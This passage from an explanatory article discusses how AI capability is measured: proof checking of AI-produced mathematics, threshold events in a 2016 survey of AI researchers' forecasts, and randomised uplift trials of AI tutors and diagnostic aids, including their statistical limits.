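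Much new work still lacks such a check. About 45% of the mathematical papers that OpenAI released that month came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Human readers have to assess the rest. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), a sign error led to the withdrawals. A proof checker would reject a step with that kind of mistake.

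Even when a formal proof is correct, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem is interesting. An AI that solves an open problem has done something people had not yet done, but this is not a controlled comparison, because hundreds of mathematicians may have worked on one problem for decades and hardly anyone on another.

### Turning graded tasks into yes-or-no events

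Forecasters turn graded tasks into events with a threshold so that they can tell whether a prediction came true. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach a series of milestones, and they published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The dates below are when the researchers' combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance of having been reached.

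| Event | Forecast in 2016 | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation | 2024 | Probably met for widely used languages |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Not established; driverless freight has run on selected routes |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | Unsettled for novels; blind tests cover short texts |

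The human baseline in the translation event is modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the 2025 WMT evaluation are good evidence that AI has passed it, although AI is still weaker in some languages.

A truck driver's job includes more than driving on a motorway. Aurora, an American company, started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. A successful trip on such a route shows that a machine can do part of the job. The event also requires the machine to be better and cheaper than a human driver, so an excellent but expensive machine would not qualify.

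Writing a bestseller is an even less direct measure of skill, because sales depend on the author's fame and the publisher's marketing, and most skilled novelists never reach the list. As with journal articles, AI can also make many attempts, so one bestseller would not show that it usually wrote as well as a bestselling novelist. Under the survey's wording, "good enough", the book doesn't need actual sales, but someone then has to judge whether it could have been a bestseller.

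Small changes in wording can alter forecasts greatly. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but expected automating every occupation to take about 120 years. The two events sound nearly the same. A forecast with a clear yes-or-no result can be scored, but the result is evidence about human-level skill only if the threshold reflects that skill.

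### Do people do better with AI?

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that compares people who have AI with people who do not. It measures the effect of giving people AI, and the AI never has to compete with a person. Researchers often express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary:

effect = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

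Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress. A gain of that size would move a student in the middle of the class up to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most.

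*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those without the tutor, which students seldom used. If one student in ten used a tutor that raised users' scores by 0.26, the average gain across all students would be 0.026. The trial is therefore useful evidence about offering a tutor to a school, but weak evidence about how much the tutor can help a student who uses it often.

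*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university and involved 30 instructors. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Students may have used the tutor to avoid practice they needed, but lower grades alone cannot establish that.

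The trials tested different tutors, students and ways of teaching, so their results do not contradict one another. The Sierra Leone result comes from the tutor's developer and depended on teachers leading the use of the tutor. An average of the three effects would be a poor measure of the value of AI tutoring. None of these results shows whether an AI tutor is better than a human one.

### Can uplift trials replace solo comparisons?

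The case for uplift trials is strongest where people will continue to do the work. A hospital that plans to give its doctors an AI needs to know whether they will diagnose patients more accurately with it, and the AI's score on an exam is only indirect evidence of that. A system that works well alone may give advice that people misunderstand or trust too much. Some researchers also worry that contests between AI and people encourage developers to build replacements for workers instead of tools that make workers more capable.

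Paskov and colleagues likewise consider most current evaluations poor at showing how AI affects its users. But their interviews also show that trials measuring this effect are difficult to run. Developers may change a model during a trial without telling the researchers. Participants' skill with AI varies and improves over time, and they usually know whether they have been given AI, so their expectations may affect the result. Suitable participants can also be too expensive, which led one researcher to recruit law students instead of practising lawyers.

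Control participants who secretly use AI make its effect look smaller. If AI would raise everyone's score by 10 points and 30% of the control group use it anyway, the measured difference is 7 points. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, or ask them afterwards whether they used AI, with no penalty for admitting it. Changes in how people work are harder to control. Developers now often run AI agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's February report, so timing one task no longer measures how much they get done.

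Many trials are also small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If researchers split 110 people equally between two groups, the margin of error would be about 0.37 standard deviations. A trial of that size could easily miss a true effect of 0.26, the size of the gain in Sierra Leone. Detecting it reliably would take more than 450 people, and more still if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students. They would also have to recruit another group to test each new model.

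Testing a model alone against people is much easier to repeat than testing people who use the model, and sometimes gives a very different answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% scored by doctors with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Since the model was not poor at these cases, the doctors who had it may have gained so little because they did not use it well.

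An AI that would be useless by itself can still help people if they catch its mistakes. To find out both what AI can do alone and whether it helps people, researchers can assign some tasks to people, some to AI and some to people with AI. They cannot do this for every question. A driverless taxi, for example, has no driver to help, so its safety still has to be compared with that of human drivers.
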